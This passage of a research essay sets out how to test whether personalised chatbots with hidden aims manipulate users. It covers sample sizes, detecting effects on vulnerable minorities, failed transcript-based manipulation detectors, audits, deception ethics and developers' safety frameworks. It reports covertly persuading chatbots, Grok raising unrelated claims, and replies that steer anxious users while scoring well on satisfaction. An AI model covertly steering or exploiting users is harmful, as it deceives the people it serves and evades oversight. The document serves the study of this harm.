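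| Persistence | The effect is still present three months after the researchers remove the aim | The data rule out a remaining effect of 0.05 SD or more |
| Breadth | People reason differently about subjects the chatbot never raised | Only their views on subjects they discussed with it change |

To test learning, researchers would need the system to record its ranking of the options before each reply and to use its second choice at random in some replies. Otherwise, they would know how well its first choice worked but not whether the second would have done better.

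A result can also fall between the two columns. If the person's own profile worked better than another person's but no better than having no profile, correct information would only have helped the chatbot avoid mistakes. Caffier and colleagues found roughly that pattern in their first experiment.

Failing to find an effect isn't enough to count against any part of the claim, so the table requires the data to rule out effects larger than 0.05 SD. That threshold is a judgement about how large an effect must be to matter. If ratings on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, it equals 1.25 points.

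### How many people it would take

The usual standards are a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. To meet them, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2 ÷ n) SD. For an effect of d SD, each group therefore needs:

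n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting the 0.034 SD effect of the covert basic-income chatbot would take about 13,600 people in each group.

Some questions are about an interaction, which is the difference between two effects. For example, to find out whether a profile makes a hidden aim more damaging to people's accuracy, researchers would compare the aim's effect with a profile and its effect without one. This comparison uses four averages instead of two, each with its own chance variation, so the number of people needed in each group doubles to 31.4 ÷ d². Detecting an interaction of 0.05 SD would take about 12,600 people in each of four groups, or about 50,000 in total.

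For some outcomes, randomising the direction of the aim removes the need for the four-group comparison. A coin toss assigns each person a direction, either caution or boldness, and the researchers measure movement in that direction. People whose chatbot has no aim should show no such movement on average, so the researchers can compare the own-profile group directly with the other-profile group. This needs only 6,300 people in each group. Accuracy and overconfidence still require the four-group comparison, because the chatbot isn't trying to move them in opposite directions for different people.

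Measuring people's answers before the experiment reduces the required sample much further. If these earlier answers predict a share R² of the variation in the final ones, researchers who adjust for them need only (1 − R²) times as many participants.

| Effect to detect | Per group, without earlier answers | If they predict half the variation | If they predict four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of 0.034 SD between two groups | 13,600 | 6,800 | 2,700 |
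| Difference of 0.05 SD between two groups | 6,300 | 3,100 | 1,300 |
| Interaction of 0.05 SD between four groups | 12,600 | 6,300 | 2,500 |
| Difference of 0.017 SD between two groups | 53,000 | 27,000 | 11,000 |

The last column is realistic for opinions. Velez and colleagues analysed 2,566 people, which would normally give a standard error of about 0.04 SD. By adjusting mainly for six earlier measures of each person's views on basic income, they reduced it to 0.018 SD, as if they had recruited nearly five times as many people. They could still reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more (2.8 × 0.018). Measures of reasoning are probably less stable from month to month, so the middle column is a safer guide for those.

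If ratings have an SD of 25, the bottom row is roughly the gain from personalisation in the large *Science* study (0.43 points out of 100). The proposed experiment would probably miss a gain that small unless the gain built up over time. If months of conversation multiplied it by five, as in the earlier example of weekly persuasion, it would reach about 0.086 SD and be easy to detect.

Researchers also have to recruit extra people because some will drop out. About 10% of participants didn't finish the five-day study, and 19% of those in the eight-week experiment didn't answer the final survey. If 30% dropped out over six months, a first stage with only the three hidden-aim groups would need about 5,600 people at the start (3 × 1,300 ÷ 0.7), which is less than twice the number Velez and colleagues recruited.

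The full six-group experiment would have to start with about 54,000 people to end with 6,300 in each group. At the $4 a week that Velez and colleagues paid, the weekly payments alone could cost up to $5.6 million. Starting with the smaller experiment is therefore sensible, especially because there would be much less reason to run the larger one if tailoring clearly failed.

One experiment would still cover only one chatbot and one kind of advice. In their meta-analysis of AI and human persuaders, Hölbling and colleagues found that about three quarters of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Researchers should repeat the first stage with another model and another topic before drawing general conclusions.

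### Finding large effects on a few people

These calculations all concern averages, which can hide serious harm to a minority. If 2% of users move by a full SD and nobody else moves, as in the earlier example, the average effect is 0.02 SD. Detecting that effect without participants' earlier answers would take about 39,000 people in each group.

The people whose ratings changed most may not be the minority who are especially easy to manipulate. If Dana rates a statement at 40 before a conversation and 62 afterwards, the chatbot may have persuaded her, or she may have moved the slider less carefully the second time. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the changes varied widely, but the spread was almost the same when the chatbot had no hidden aim, so it doesn't prove that some people were especially easy to manipulate.

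Comparing the spreads is a better test, but it isn't very sensitive. In the example, the affected 2% would increase the standard deviation of the ratings by only 1%. If ratings follow a bell curve, detecting that would take around 80,000 people in each group. Equal spreads also wouldn't prove that everyone responded alike, since a chatbot might have its largest effect on people who would otherwise have drifted the other way.

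If researchers could identify the vulnerable people in advance, 16 of them in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 1 SD. So it makes sense to predict who is at risk, such as people who are lonely or already rely heavily on a chatbot, and recruit more of them. Researchers have to make the prediction before they see the results, because subgroups can differ by chance. Velez and colleagues estimated the covert effect at 0.060 SD for people who had trusted their platform beforehand and 0.021 SD for those who hadn't. Chance could easily explain this almost threefold difference (P = 0.38).

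Researchers could also test each person many times. Suppose that over six months the chatbot helps someone with 100 small choices between equally good options, and each time a coin toss decides which option it favours. A person who ignores the chatbot will pick the favoured option about 50 times. Among 5,000 people who ignored it, about 90 would pick the favoured option more than 60 times by chance. If 400 out of 5,000 did, the chatbot would clearly be steering at least some of them, even if the average had hardly moved. The researchers could then check whether more people passed 60 when the chatbot had the right profile.

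### Why reading transcripts is not enough

Having software search conversations for manipulation would be much cheaper. Shen and colleagues tried this with four existing methods, which together gave each of their 1,035 conversations nine scores. Some scores recorded whether the chatbot had used manipulative tactics, and others rated its truthfulness or fairness. The researchers compared the scores with how much each participant's belief had changed.

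The most predictive score, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137 with the size of the change, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, and each could be due to chance.

This test was harsh because the researchers counted changes in either direction. Most of that variation seems to have had nothing to do with manipulation, so even a perfect detector would have scored badly. When they took direction into account, the best correlation fell to 0.095. Shen and colleagues also point out that the methods may still be good at recognising manipulative language, as intended. But a company can't use them to show that its chatbot doesn't change people's beliefs.

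A single transcript also can't show whether the chatbot would have given Dana the same advice if she weren't afraid of failing. An auditor can find out by asking the same question many times and changing one fact about the user each time. If the chatbot mentions Friday's deadline mostly when its notes describe an anxious user, it is adapting to anxiety. The auditor would then have to judge whether the adaptation helps Dana decide or exploits her.

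Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion in this way because the persuasion must show up in what the chatbot says. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. But Grok's remarks were easy to notice because they had nothing to do with what people had asked. An audit that always used a blank account would miss a chatbot that changed its advice only for anxious users.

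Users' ratings may not reveal the problem either. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that their covert chatbot had answered by mentioning basic income, and had the openly persuasive version answer them too. They scored both replies with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The covert reply scored higher 67% of the time. If real users have the same preferences, a company that monitors only satisfaction would have little reason to suspect the covert chatbot.

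### Simulated users, company records and outside access

Simulated users are useful for checking how a chatbot behaves before real people talk to it. A researcher can run thousands of conversations overnight and harm nobody. But simulations can misrepresent even the chatbot's behaviour. In their study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones, probably because the simulated people behaved differently from the real ones.

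Velez and colleagues had a similar problem when they replayed real opening messages to test the chatbot's secret instructions. The chatbot raised basic income in 30% of test conversations when it was supposed to argue for the policy and 23% when it was supposed to argue against it. The gap was wider in live use. Simulations are even less reliable for estimating how far real people will change their minds, so they can help researchers design the six-month experiment but can't replace it.

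Company records can instead show how often people are exposed. Velez and colleagues classified conversations on their own platform and found that 1.8% concerned economic problems and another 4.5% everyday money and work, compared with 0.04% for abortion. A company could count conversations about personal advice in the same way and combine that count with an experimental estimate of each exposure's effect. But its records rarely show what people decided after closing the chatbot, or what they would have decided without it.

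Companies are also best placed to run part of the experiment. They could switch memory off for a random subset of consenting participants, then ask all participants to complete the reasoning tasks. This would cost little and involve no hidden aim. It would show whether the personalisation people already use affects how they think, but not whether personalisation would help someone manipulate them.

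Outsiders shouldn't have to rely on the results a company chooses to publish. To check for customised manipulation, an independent auditor would need to see the chatbot's hidden instructions, the user information that reaches the model, records of any payments tied to the chatbot's recommendations, and the results of the company's own experiments. The auditor would also need to be able to change a test user's profile. Real users' profiles are sensitive, but auditors could do most of this work with invented ones.

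### Consent, debriefing and limits on harm

The experiment requires deception, because participants who knew about the hidden aim could guard against it. Researchers can still ask people to agree to be deceived. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, without saying what it would be about. An ethics board approved the deception in the study by Shen and colleagues. The researchers avoided extreme or illegal subjects and told participants about the chatbot's hidden aim at the end.

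Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit without users' consent. For months, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them, without telling the moderators or the users. Some of the AI accounts claimed invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor. Before writing some comments, the system inferred the recipient's personal characteristics from their earlier posts. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after a public outcry the researchers decided not to publish the results.

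The users in the experiment had come to argue with other people, and they had no chance to refuse to take part. Some of them may have confided in a counsellor who didn't exist. One can defend the experiment by arguing that people behave naturally only when they don't know they are being studied, and that real manipulators won't ask for consent. But the secrecy seems less necessary given the basic-income experiment, in which people consented to take part and the covert persuasion made them only slightly more suspicious.

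A six-month experiment would need stricter safeguards than an experiment with one conversation. The chatbot should drop its hidden aim whenever someone raises health, debt, a relationship or another subject where bad advice could do serious harm. An independent monitor should be able to see which group each person is in and stop the experiment early. Problems can also arise without a hidden aim. In a pilot for the five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, and they changed its instructions for every group.

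These limits would probably make the chatbot look less dangerous than it could be, because they exclude the people and decisions that cause most concern. For vulnerable people, it would be better to test safeguards by randomly giving some of them a less flattering chatbot, or one with no memory, and seeing whether they fare better than those who keep the ordinary version.

Telling participants about the deception afterwards may not undo its effect. Akbulut and colleagues' study of harmful manipulation used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood the deception. After six months, once participants know the study's aim, the researchers should also measure their opinions and reasoning again and offer further help to anyone who still shows an effect.

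### What developers test now

Google DeepMind has published the most specific threshold. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to add to harm at a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't say how large a change would count as substantial.

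The threshold doesn't mention personalisation, and customised manipulation could do a lot of harm without reaching it. For some other risks, including biological weapons, the framework has a lower level that covers significant but not severe harm, but it has none for manipulation. A chatbot that slowly made a small minority of users dependent on it might therefore trigger no response under this part of the framework.

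Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation, among other risks. Its manipulation results for that model come from experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on policies, investments and supplements, none of which used a personalised chatbot. However, the framework calls for testing models with suitable additions, to reflect the systems people are likely to build with them. A long-term memory of the user would be an obvious addition.

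In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. These steps may stop some customers from using ChatGPT for propaganda, but they don't measure how ChatGPT affects the person using it. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

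Outside researchers mostly test how models behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models would argue for harmful positions, and found that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had become worse. A model that refuses to manipulate people is safer, however persuasive it could be. But a chatbot that refuses to promote extremism may still be willing to promote an overpriced course.

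The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring the missing test. Companies that sign it must assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and the code's description of that risk includes personalised targeting. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A company that took both the targeting and the outcomes seriously would have to measure how a personalised chatbot affects real people.
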